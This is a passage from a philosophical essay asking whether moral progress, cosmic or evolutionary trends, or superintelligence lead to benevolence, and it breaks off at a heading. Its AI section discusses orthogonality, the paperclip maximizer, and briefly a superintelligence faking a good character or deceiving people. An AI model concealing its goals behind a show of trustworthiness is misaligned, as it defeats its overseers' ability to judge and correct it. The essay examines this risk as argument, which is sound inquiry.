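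One can also believe in moral progress without treating it as either discovery or a bargain. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer describes institutions that store moral improvements, pass them on and allow later generations to add to them. For example, a court can keep enforcing a ban on torture after the people who fought for the ban have died. Sauer argues that moral realism cannot account for this kind of progress. On his account, progress depends on conditions that can change, since courts can also be packed or closed.

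### Street's challenge and the realist reply

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street published an objection that would apply even if every society agreed. Natural selection has shaped people's basic values, including the conviction that they should look after their children. A realist has to say how this shaping relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, selection could have pushed people's values almost anywhere, and only a remarkable coincidence would have left them near the truth. If they are related, it is presumably because ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants because the children survived, whether or not anyone ought to care for them.

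Huemer accepts much of this. He thinks selection and tribal competition explain why people have believed that their own group matters most, that conquest is glorious and that adulterous women deserve death. But he attributes liberal values to reason, because they oppose these biases. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek similarly argue that debunkers cannot dismiss the principle of equal concern for complete strangers as an adaptation, because natural selection would be unlikely to favour it.

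However, a belief that is not an adaptation can still be unrelated to truth. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that concern for strangers may be a side effect of selection, and Cofnas similarly argues that Street's challenge covers moral beliefs that rest on empathy.

Huemer also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything, yet people know that seven is prime, so he argues that moral facts need not cause anything for people to know them. The comparison helps him against anyone who finds all knowledge of such facts mysterious, but it helps less against Street, because getting sums right has practical benefits. Someone who sees three wolves enter a thicket and two leave is much more likely to survive if she concludes that one is still inside. Nobody has shown that recognising strangers as equals would have protected her in the same way.

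Other realists, such as David Enoch, look for a third factor that connects selection to moral truth. If survival is generally good, and selection favours beliefs that promote survival, then many evolved beliefs will be roughly correct without anyone perceiving a moral fact. Street objects that this argument assumes a moral truth, that survival is good, to show that people can know moral truths. Realists answer that people can't defend any human faculty without relying on some of its results, as when they check their eyesight by looking again. This dispute is about which assumptions are fair, and more historical evidence would not settle it.

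### Judging the past by present values

Anyone who calls the trend progress has to judge it by some standard, usually one from the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends watch the sun set over the sea and each sees a path of light on the water leading straight to their own feet. Likewise, people in any period will find that history leads towards their own values.

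A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a society's values change slightly in a random direction every year. The typical distance between its current values and its past values then grows with the square root of the time between them. A historian who judges the past by today's values will therefore find the society of 400 years ago about twice as mistaken as the society of 100 years ago, and will see steady improvement over those 400 years. The historian would reach the same conclusion whatever values the society had ended up with.

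Random drift would not make separate societies alike, so the selection effect does not remove Huemer's evidence of convergence. It does weaken his inference that they converged on the right values. It also weakens his point that the changes are coherent, because most people find their own values coherent. A medieval bishop could have said that obedience to God, king and husband formed a coherent outlook. Evidence from people who have lived under both systems is harder to dismiss. Freed slaves condemned slavery long before modern liberal values became dominant, and their testimony is good evidence that it harmed them. But people can accept that slavery harms slaves without accepting that a stranger's harm matters as much as their own.

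The same habit of mind affects predictions. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans about nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks. Among people who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91 percent thought more Americans would want this in twenty years, compared with only 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder. The respondents' own views influenced their forecasts on all nine topics.

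People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the researchers found that this tendency was stronger when people predicted future agreement. In a second study, with 602 participants recruited online, supporters of Donald Trump estimated that 49 percent of participants supported him and that 57 percent would a year later. His opponents estimated 37 percent and expected a fall to 29 percent, so at least one side had to be wrong.

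The bias also appeared outside the United States. Of 711 people in Britain, China, Japan and the Netherlands, 62 percent expected most of their compatriots to share their political position in twenty years, compared with about 33 percent by chance. The effect was not significant in the Netherlands.

Rogers and colleagues also tested whether believing that their view is objectively correct affects people's forecasts. They asked owners of Apple and Android phones to write either why a sensible person might share their preference or why a sensible person might prefer the rival system. Of those who defended their own choice, 85 percent expected it to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 percent of those who defended the other. Moral realists regard their values as objective, so they may be especially prone to expect others to adopt them. This is a reason to discount the feeling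 that liberal values are bound to win, though it isn't evidence for or against realism, and some of these forecasts may well be right.

The feeling may also do harm. The researchers sent fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses on a Democratic list, telling half the recipients that the party's candidate for governor of Florida was leading in a poll and half that he was losing. The emails that said he was leading brought in 145 donations, and those that said he was losing brought in 196. An election lead differs from a long moral trend, but the result suggests that people who expect their side to win anyway may do less to help it win.

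### How much agreement would be needed

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will come to agree enough to produce a future close to the best one possible. They call such agreement "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. Under WAM-convergence, most people with power hold the correct view of what makes the future good, and they act on it. The motivational condition is met by people who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they learned that they were mistaken. Someone who only wants to help the poor, and would go on doing so whatever the arguments, does not meet it.

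The standard is high because Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. They think WAM-convergence is unlikely, even in good conditions.

People with very different outlooks already agree about health, wealth and freedom, but this agreement may not last once people have plenty of these goods, because they are useful for almost any purpose. For example, one person might think a good life consists of pleasure, and another might think it consists of getting what one wants. Today both want cures for disease. With technology that can reshape minds, each would value the other's results less as they pursued their own ideals further. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which a person has hardly any wants left, which the second would see as close to worthless.

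Most people have also done very little moral reflection, so small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have just left the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly two miles apart after a hundred miles. Better advice would not necessarily lead people to agree. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians already do, and may reject reasoning that leads to a conclusion they find alien.

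Extreme wealth might make people more generous, because there is a limit to how many houses anyone can enjoy. So far the evidence is weak. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn roughly $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that income. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting more copies of oneself or more monuments than a rival.

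Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either moral realists or antirealists should expect WAM-convergence. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there are none, people have to decide for themselves how to weigh pleasure against achievement, which experiences are best and how far to trust their first intuitions, and there is no reason for them all to choose alike. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about what kind of mind to fill the galaxy with.

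Many people take the middle position that humans would eventually agree with one another but not with aliens or machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument makes this less plausible. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle such detailed questions, so agreement among humans would probably require something that would lead every kind of mind to the same view, such as overwhelmingly better arguments for it.

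The claim that kindness is inevitable requires much less than this. Two people can disagree completely about the best use of a distant galaxy while both refusing to let a stranger starve. Benevolence could therefore be widespread even if WAM-convergence fails.

### Victims who cannot speak for themselves

Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue where attitudes have become more illiberal. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the treatment of animals and the growth of imprisonment as counterexamples. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, including about 200 million chickens a day. Huemer could say that he meant attitudes, not practices, and Cofnas points out that concern for animal welfare has grown in many countries even though animals cannot protest. But if slaughter has grown along with concern, the change in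 attitudes has done little for most of the animals.

The example also bears on what caused past progress. Slaves revolted, workers went on strike and women marched. If such resistance caused much of the progress, the same process will not help beings who cannot resist. Chickens cannot organise, and people who might exist in the future cannot complain if nobody creates them. Engineers may one day be able to design digital minds that never object to servitude and even enjoy it, though their servitude could still be wrong. In these cases, the outcome depends on whether people with power care without being forced to.

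Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. Suppose a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. They could bargain for what they value most, as a collector with a tiny share of the world's wealth can still buy most of the surviving coins of one Roman ruler. If most people cared little about digital minds and could treat them well with little sacrifice, those who cared a great deal could pay for better treatment. Or if most people wanted a pleasant society in the Milky Way and a minority wanted to fill the other reachable galaxies with happy beings, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted.

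Trade works best between people who want different things. If two groups each want to use every available galaxy to worship their own god, neither has much to offer the other. Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who love animals meet their demands. Suppose that 1 percent of all resources went into carrying out such threats and the rest into good things. If harms and benefits counted equally, the total value would fall from 100 to 98. If harms counted a hundred times as much, it would fall to −1, making the future worse than nothing.

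These considerations led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future* he put its expected value at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and he now says 5 to 10 percent. Both figures are personal judgements, and even with the higher one he is far from thinking that a good outcome is assured.

A bargain can protect a chicken or a digital mind only if someone with something to offer takes its side. When fewer people take part in the bargaining, it is less likely that any of them will care about those who are absent, so Moorhouse and MacAskill count the concentration of power among the main obstacles to their more hopeful route.

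## Whether the universe favours good civilizations

If humans ever meet a much older civilization, they may have nothing to bargain with. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev accepted that risk when he used a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria, in Crimea, to send messages to nearby stars in 1999, 2001 and 2003. He consulted few people beforehand. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, an essay written after Zaitsev's death, Smart (2021) says Zaitsev believed that anyone able to receive the messages would be more advanced than humans and "inherently more good".

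In *Shouting at the Cosmos*, the astronomer and novelist David Brin (2006) complained that a few dozen radio astronomers were risking everyone's future by sending messages to aliens without asking biologists or historians what usually happens when strangers meet. He says he never objected to sending messages, but wanted a wide debate first. He also argued that if advanced aliens are altruistic, as some people assume, and have chosen to stay silent, humans might do well to stay silent too until they learn why.

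Zaitsev's published arguments don't depend on the recipients being good. In *Rationale for METI*, he argued that if every civilization only listens, none will hear anything, so somebody has to speak first. He also thought a civilization that hides out of fear will die of apathy. In *The SETI Paradox*, he wrote that humans know of only one case of consciousness, their own, and could not tell a peaceful sender from an aggressive one in disguise. But Brin remembered him as a sincere believer in a "beneficent cosmos", according to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar research. The physicist James Benford, who debated him at a Royal Society meeting in 2010, concluded that Zaitsev thought sending messages was right in principle and didn't much care whether anyone received them.

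Probably nobody will detect the 1999 message. Benford and John Billingham calculated that a dish like Zaitsev's could clearly detect it from only 3 light years away, and that the much larger Square Kilometre Array, then being planned, could do so from 19. The target stars were between 32 and 70 light years away. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a listener with equally good electronics would need about three times the array's collecting area at the nearest target and about 14 times at the farthest. A more advanced civilization could presumably build such a telescope, so the only civilizations able to detect the messages are those whose character matters most.

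Zaitsev (2007), in *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages*, replied that astronomers already take a greater risk when they track asteroids by radar. None of the 1,223 radar transmissions he examined pointed at a catalogued star, but the beams sweep across the sky, where a civilization spread through the galaxy could notice them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would ban only deliberate messages, but it doesn't show how a recipient would behave. To support his optimism, Zaitsev would need some reason to think that civilizations become kinder as they advance.

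### Spencer's law and Huxley's reply

In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer claimed that all progress follows one law, by which everything develops from the uniform to the varied. In his examples, a seed made of a single substance grows into a tree with bark and leaves. A tribe in which everyone does the same work becomes a nation with judges and archbishops, where one town makes lace and another makes stockings. He thought the same law governed the Earth, languages and the arts.

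Spencer left human happiness out of this definition because he wanted to study the changes "considered apart from our interests". His law therefore can't show that progress makes anyone kinder, since a cruel institution, such as a secret police force with many departments, can be more varied in its parts than a village council.

Spencer had a separate argument, based on adaptation, that people would become kind. As the libertarian writer George H. Smith explains it, Spencer believed that human nature can change almost without limit and that people's feelings adapt to the life they lead. War had suited people to fighting and obedience. Trade and voluntary cooperation would gradually suit them to respecting one another, until most people wanted justice for others as well as for themselves. Spencer considered this outcome inevitable, but his argument assumes that social life will keep rewarding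 respect for others. By the same reasoning, people who live as slave owners or prison guards would become better suited to those roles.

In *Social Statics* (1851) Spencer argued that injustice ruins those who practise it, a claim that historians can check. He gave the example of slavery, which he said the southern American states were abandoning one after another because it had impoverished them. Ten years later eleven of those states left the Union, largely to protect slavery, which was still profitable. At 60 Spencer still believed in his ideal society but thought it much further away than he had supposed. The original book had a chapter called "The Evanescence of Evil", and in the contents of *Social Statics, abridged and revised* (1892) he added "[? Diminution]" to the title.

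The biologist Thomas Huxley attacked the whole approach in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. He blamed much of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral ones had too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution could explain both without giving anyone a reason to prefer the philanthropist. In an introduction he added a year later, he pointed out that evolution also includes changes from complex forms to simpler ones, which Spencer's law leaves out.

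Huxley concluded that societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence, making laws to restrain the strong and helping as many people as possible to survive. The critic Leslie Stephen (1893), in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that if humans had to fight the universe, they "may get the worst of it". Huxley's contrast also has a problem, because the people who make laws are products of evolution too, as he conceded in a note to the lecture.

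He also exaggerated when he said that virtue is opposed in all respects to what brings success in the struggle for existence. Marmosets that feed one another's young are a counterexample. But his point about conditions still holds, since natural selection made marmosets generous and also made chimpanzees good at killing their neighbours.

### Teilhard and Wright

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought the cosmic trend had an end point. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he proposed that all matter has an inner side, which becomes more conscious as matter becomes more complex. Atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells eventually form animals that think. He argued that because humans live on a globe of limited size, their growing numbers and communications press them together, and their minds form a layer of thought around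 the planet, which he called the noosphere. He expected this layer to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point.

Teilhard argued that in the last stage, minds can unite fully only through love. Force can herd people together, but he thought it couldn't unite them as persons, since a person absorbed into a mass loses what made them a person. In his view, only love joins people while letting them remain themselves.

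Even if Teilhard was right about what full unity requires, people might never achieve it. They could remain divided, or form the human anthill he feared, held together by coercion. He thought something must already be drawing minds towards unity and identified it with the Christian God, so his confidence rests much more on theology than on fossil evidence. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the book in 1961, called most of it nonsense. Teilhard was less certain about the ending than many of his admirers. He accepted that evil might shrink as humanity approached the end, but also that it might grow alongside the good and split humanity in two.

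The journalist Robert Wright tried to do without the theology in *Nonzero* (2000). A zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is another's loss, as in poker. In a non-zero-sum game both can gain, as in trade. Wright argued that history multiplies games of the second kind:

1. Someone invents a better way to move goods or information, such as writing, money or the telegraph.
2. People who could not deal with each other before now can, and both sides stand to gain.
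3. Societies that organise themselves to collect these gains grow richer and stronger than those that don't.
4. Other societies copy them or lose to them, so cooperation spreads over larger areas.
5. People come to depend on distant strangers, and have a reason to keep them alive and to see things from their side.

The first four steps describe a real mechanism, and it could work on any planet whose inhabitants compete and invent things. The fifth step applies only to the people in the deal. The Atlantic slave trade was a non-zero-sum game for the African rulers who sold captives, the British merchants who shipped them and the planters who bought them. Better ships made that cooperation possible, and the captives suffered as a result. Wright knew that groups often cooperate in order to fight other groups, and he thought growing complexity was far more certain than a good outcome. His book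 supports the claim that cooperation tends to grow, but kindness would need some further cause.

### Smart's networks

Smart also starts from biology, but he compares the universe to an embryo. In a developing embryo, chance molecular events still lead to a predictable adult. He suggests that the universe may reproduce, as some cosmologists have proposed, and that selection among universes could have given ours a similar course of development. Civilizations on different planets would then differ in their details but pass through the same stages. He thinks one of those stages is machine life that is smarter and more empathic than its biological ancestors.

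He links complexity to kindness through networks. He holds that life advances the success of networks more than that of individuals or groups, and that ethics and empathy hold the most complex networks together and therefore grow as the networks do. His evidence comes from Pinker and from Rutger Bregman's *Humankind*, so it concerns only humans. He acknowledges that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs" and calls Brin's request for debate the most helpful position.

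An embryo develops reliably because it inherits instructions that worked for its ancestors. Many embryos with faulty instructions died without passing them on. A civilization has no parent civilization to inherit a tested plan from, so Smart has to assume that the universe itself descended from earlier universes. Even then, selection would favour universes that leave many offspring. In the physicist Lee Smolin's version of the idea, new universes form inside black holes, so selection favours universes with many black holes, whether or not anyone in them is kind.

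Smart also argues that organisms become more predictable as they mature, citing old people with fixed routines. But being predictable doesn't make someone kind, since an old miser is as predictable as an old philanthropist. A reader objected that adults seem stable partly because embryos with serious defects never become adults. Smart answered that mature organisms also have better internal controls. This is true of bodies, but we can't check whether it is true of civilizations because we have no young and old ones to compare.

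Another of his ideas suggests that aliens could be harmless without being kind. He expects advanced civilizations to shrink their machines and live in ever smaller and denser spaces instead of spreading to the stars. If so, humans would have little to fear from them.

### Energy and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord (2022) base it on physics. They want to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a physical bias towards larger and smarter civilizations that are better at finding and using free energy, the energy available to do work. In a passage quoted in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, they draw on the physicist Jeremy England's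 hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. England proposed that when an outside source such as sunlight keeps pumping energy into matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that were good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat.

The physics behind this begins with a comparison between a process and its exact reverse:

chance of the process / chance of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their absolute temperature, and k is a constant of nature. A burning log releases so much heat that the ratio is astronomically large, which is why ashes never turn back into logs. But the formula only compares a process with the same process run backwards. It does not rank a forest, a forest fire and a city by likelihood, and it has no term for intelligence. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the manifesto's stronger idea as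 a "simple and powerful principle" that favours ever more complex and intelligent life, but England's hypothesis doesn't establish such a principle.

Even if the bias exists, it need not favour good civilizations. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting human body about 1.4, roughly 7,000 times as much, so by this measure people are far more advanced than stars. But a nurse and a torturer use about the same power, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. The manifesto doesn't really claim that it does. It says that civilizations turn energy into "utility", without showing that the utility belongs to anyone besides those who capture the energy, and it declares no particular allegiance to biological life. By this standard, Carlsmith's locust, which burns galaxies to spread faster, would be following the will of the universe.

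A more modest argument is that abundant energy makes people richer and safer, and Welzel's surveys suggest that rich and safe people often become more tolerant. But that would be a fact about human psychology, and an alien that felt secure might stop needing anyone else.

### Gould's drunkard

All these writers treat growing complexity as a sign that something is pushing life upwards. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that complexity can grow without any such push. He described a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to take him one way as the other, but the wall stops him and the gutter doesn't, so he eventually falls into the gutter even though nothing draws him there.

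Life also began close to a wall, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live independently. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at that wall. In every period, each moves one step up or down in complexity at random, but stays put if a step down would take it through the wall. After 100 periods, the typical lineage is about six steps from the wall and the most complex is more than 30 steps away. After 10,000 periods, the most complex is more than 300 steps away, but the most common position is still at the wall. Gould thought the history of life looked like this. Bacteria have dominated it from the start, and large animals are a thin tail at one end.

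Biologists can test whether something drives life towards greater complexity by studying lineages that are already well above the minimum complexity for life. If there is such a drive, descendants in these lineages should be more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler. Gould cited Daniel McShea's measurements of mammalian backbones, which showed no such bias. Many parasites have become simpler, losing organs that their ancestors had.

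Wright replied that arms races do push evolution towards intelligence, because predators that hunt more cleverly favour prey that escape more cleverly. He may be right about some lineages. The dispute matters little to him, though, because he thinks some species will eventually become intelligent even if evolution wanders at random.

The first cells could neither care about others nor enjoy hurting them. Random change from that starting point would eventually produce some species with a great deal of sympathy, and humans could be one of them even if no law of progress favours kindness. The same random change would also produce species capable of more cruelty than any before them, and one species could be both the most sympathetic and the most cruel.

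### Which traits evolve repeatedly

Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life started again, it would probably not produce humans. Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist whose work on ancient fossils the book had praised, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases in which unrelated lineages arrived at the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with a lens, bats and dolphins both find prey by echo, and crows and apes both solve difficult problems. He concluded that only a few designs work well and evolution repeatedly produces them, so something like humans was nearly inevitable on a suitable planet.

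An experiment with bacteria gives some support to each of them. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 nearly identical populations of *E. coli* and let them evolve under the same conditions. All 12 evolved to grow faster on the sugar he fed them, but only one evolved to feed on citrate, another chemical in the flasks, and it took about 31,000 generations. When Zachary Blount restarted that population from frozen samples, some from after about generation 20,000 evolved the ability again, but no earlier ones did. The population had needed earlier mutations that happened to make the ability easier to evolve.

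Conway Morris is probably right that some traits recur widely. Helping one's own group is one of them, since it appears in marmosets, magpies and ants. But evolution has also repeatedly favoured living at another's expense. Raiding other ant colonies for workers has evolved several times, and Sara Weinstein and Armand Kuris (2016) counted at least 223 separate origins of parasitism among animals.

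There are far fewer examples of benevolence towards outsiders who can't repay it. There are stories of animals rescuing or adopting members of another group or species, such as the bonobo who carried a stranger's infant, but nobody has shown that a lasting concern for outsiders evolved repeatedly. Conway Morris could answer that we shouldn't expect to find it in other animals, because only a species with language can extend its sympathy so far. That would leave humans as the only known case, and one case can't show whether a trait evolves reliably, like faster growth in Lenski's bacteria, or rarely, like their ability to feed on citrate.

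### Whether aggressive civilizations destroy themselves

The survival argument could hold even if evolution doesn't favour kindness. Centauri Dreams' *The Pros and Cons of METI* (2011) attributes it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who suggested that hostile societies will probably destroy themselves or decay before they can travel between stars. Technology that can move a ship at a tenth of the speed of light can also wreck a planet. A civilization that settles its quarrels by force will sooner or later use such technology on itself, so the civilizations that last will be peaceful.

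Like Jill Tarter's similar argument, this gives no reason to expect kindness towards outsiders, which would include humans. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 young civilizations, 40 are self-destructive, 30 are kind to everyone, and 30 are orderly at home but indifferent to outsiders. One in ten of the self-destructive civilizations survives its dangerous period, as does half of each other group.

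| Type | At the start | Chance of survival | Survivors | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructive | 40 | 10% | 4 | 12% |
| Kind | 30 | 50% | 15 | 44% |
| Orderly but indifferent | 30 | 50% | 15 | 44% |

Kind civilizations rise from 30 percent of the total to 44 percent of the survivors. If every self-destructive civilization perished, the figure would reach only 50 percent, because the process does not favour kind civilizations over indifferent ones. Some aggressors could also survive by conquering their whole planet. Such a state would have no rivals left to fight, and it might pass through the dangerous period more safely than a planet of 200 independent countries with nuclear weapons.

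A stronger argument would have to show that concern for outsiders itself helps a civilization to last. If kind and indifferent civilizations began in equal numbers, and kind ones were only 10 percent more likely to survive each of ten crises, they would come to outnumber the indifferent ones by 2.6 to one. Perhaps people who care about strangers are better at keeping the peace among distant colonies. But kindness might equally be a handicap, as Carlsmith fears.

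Which civilizations humans would meet also depends on how widely the survivors spread. Suppose each surviving indifferent civilization settles ten stars, while each kind one stays at its home star to avoid disturbing life elsewhere, and the few self-destructive survivors also hold one star each. Then kind civilizations hold only about 9 percent of the settled stars, although they make up 44 percent of the survivors.

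Sagan did not think the argument justified sending messages. Brin reports that Sagan believed in altruistic aliens but called such broadcasts unwise and immature, and wanted newcomers to listen quietly for a long time first. Listening and sending carry different risks. If each of the 34 survivors in the table heard a message, and all the kind ones answered but only one in ten of the others did, nearly 90 percent of the replies would come from kind civilizations. But 19 of the 34 would be unkind or indifferent, and most of those would learn where the message came from without replying.

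## Whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent

Several companies are already trying to build a superintelligence. If intelligence leads to kindness, making it intelligent enough would also make it kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has some sympathy with this hope. He argues that anyone who thinks intelligence has no practical bearing on goals cannot consistently believe that education makes people better.

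The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the opposing view in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which an agent can sit almost anywhere. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Without any hostility toward people, it turns them and the rest of the Earth into paperclips because it can use their atoms.

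The thesis concerns what is possible, so it contradicts only the claim that every advanced mind must be benevolent. Someone could accept that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible and still expect nearly all the minds that people build to be kind. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such combination is possible in at least some environment. An AI that changes its goal because others will then bargain with it is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one.

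### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI kind:

1. It might treat people well as a means to something else it wants.
2. It might acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent.
3. It might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

They argued that each was either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately brought it about.

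Kindness motivated by self-interest weakens as one side becomes much stronger, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows. Fox gave the example of how humans treat animals, particularly horses. Lincoln Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is growing even though animals can't retaliate. His reply is a good reason to think humans can come to care about the powerless, but it doesn't show that self-interest would make the powerful kind, because people who campaign for horses don't expect the horses to repay them.

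The forum post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* gives a probability of more than 90 percent that cooperative agents with ethics at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world. It expresses less confidence that those agents will include humans among their partners, a separate claim that optimists often combine with the first. Western Europeans had stopped enslaving one another by the time they began enslaving Africans, and AIs could likewise deal fairly with each other while ignoring us.

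A lasting good character seems more promising. Most people find it hard to fake one for decades because they give themselves away, so the easiest way to seem trustworthy is often to be trustworthy. But a superintelligence might control everything it reveals, and so get the rewards of a good character without having one. Developers could remove this advantage if they could read its goals directly, but someone would first have to invent a way to do so.

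People sometimes begin by helping others for the sake of their reputation and end up caring about them. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox edited, attributes the description of this shift to Immanuel Kant and argues that a powerful AI is unlikely to go through it. The reason lies in how a standard rational agent makes decisions. It chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

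expected utility of *a* = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given *a*) × (utility of the outcome)

Learning improves the agent's probabilities, but nothing in the formula changes its utilities, which represent what it wants. The agent evaluates adopting a new goal as it would any other action, by the goal it already has. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a million if it comes to love people. It will keep its goal, however well it understands love.

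Cannon objected that people and even existing programs have several competing goals, and that the balance between them shifts with context. But an agent can shift between its existing goals without acquiring a new one. He also doubted that a superintelligence would pursue a simple goal so far that it destroyed the setting in which the goal makes sense, for example by wiping out everyone who plays chess in order to win at chess. This reasoning might give a chess-playing AI grounds to spare a few opponents, but an AI could make paperclips without any people.

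Fox's argument about complex goals is that humans can survive in only a narrow range of possible arrangements of atoms, so an AI whose goal was chosen without regard to humans will probably push the world outside that range. This assumes that the AI wants to rearrange much of the world. An AI with modest ambitions might leave most of it alone, though not out of benevolence. Cannon shares Fox's practical conclusion that engineers should build benevolence in rather than wait for it to appear.

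### The argument from moral truth

If Huemer is right that people have spent centuries discovering moral truths, a superintelligence might discover the rest in an afternoon. The argument that it would then behave well has three premises:

1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence would learn these facts.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral fact is motivated to act on it (moral internalism).
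4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung points out, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

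A superintelligent AI that acted morally would protect humans only if morality required their survival. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that discovers that maximising pleasure is the whole of morality. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the AI would have a moral reason to convert them into something better at it. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that the AI could leave humans the Milky Way and convert the rest of the accessible universe.

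One defence of the argument uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt just as much when it comes. On this view, a fully rational person would see that the day of the week is irrelevant, and a mind millions of times more intelligent than any human should see just as easily that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The defence also relies on Huemer's comparison between ethics and mathematics, since a mind able to take over the world would have to know mathematics.

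Parfit's example is awkward for this defence because his man makes no factual mistake. He understands calendars and pain, and he acts consistently on what he cares about. If he is irrational, it is because he cares about the wrong things, so he illustrates how someone can be intelligent without having good goals. To say that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be rational in this richer sense assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but a complete devotion to paperclips need not contain any. The comparison with mathematics is no stronger here than in Huemer's own argument, because being wrong about the worth of paperclips would not stop an AI from making more of them.

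Aaronson is more cautious. He argues that an AI built to make paperclips would need to master human moral philosophy if it had to deceive people. He accepts that it might never use this knowledge to question its own goal, but he doesn't think that outcome is obvious. That seems right, and it leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent.

### Feeling what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce proposes a different link between knowledge and motivation. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a perfected form of this ability, which would understand every creature's experience first-hand. It couldn't casually hurt anyone, because it would feel their pain as its own. In his view, a sociopath who knows that a victim suffers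 but doesn't care doesn't grasp a fact about the world, and ordinary people share this failing to a lesser degree.

An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) similarly argues that superintelligences can reliably benefit humans only if they understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer. Such superintelligences would have to be rational agents, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge. One suggested reason is that every rational agent wants knowledge, since it helps with any goal. But this shared desire could also lead superintelligences to experiment on people.

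Pearce's argument covers only minds that have the ability he describes, so it does not show that whatever people build will be benevolent. He accepts that an unconscious AI could be powerful, and that someone could program it to fill the world with bliss or misery without it knowing the difference. A commenter on the essay added that his account relies on a mind modelling others with the same machinery it uses to model itself. Human empathy may have begun that way, but an AI could predict pain as a meteorologist predicts rain. Even Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence might turn a person's matter into what he calls a "blissful smart angel", and many people would not regard that as being saved.

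### What moral internalism implies

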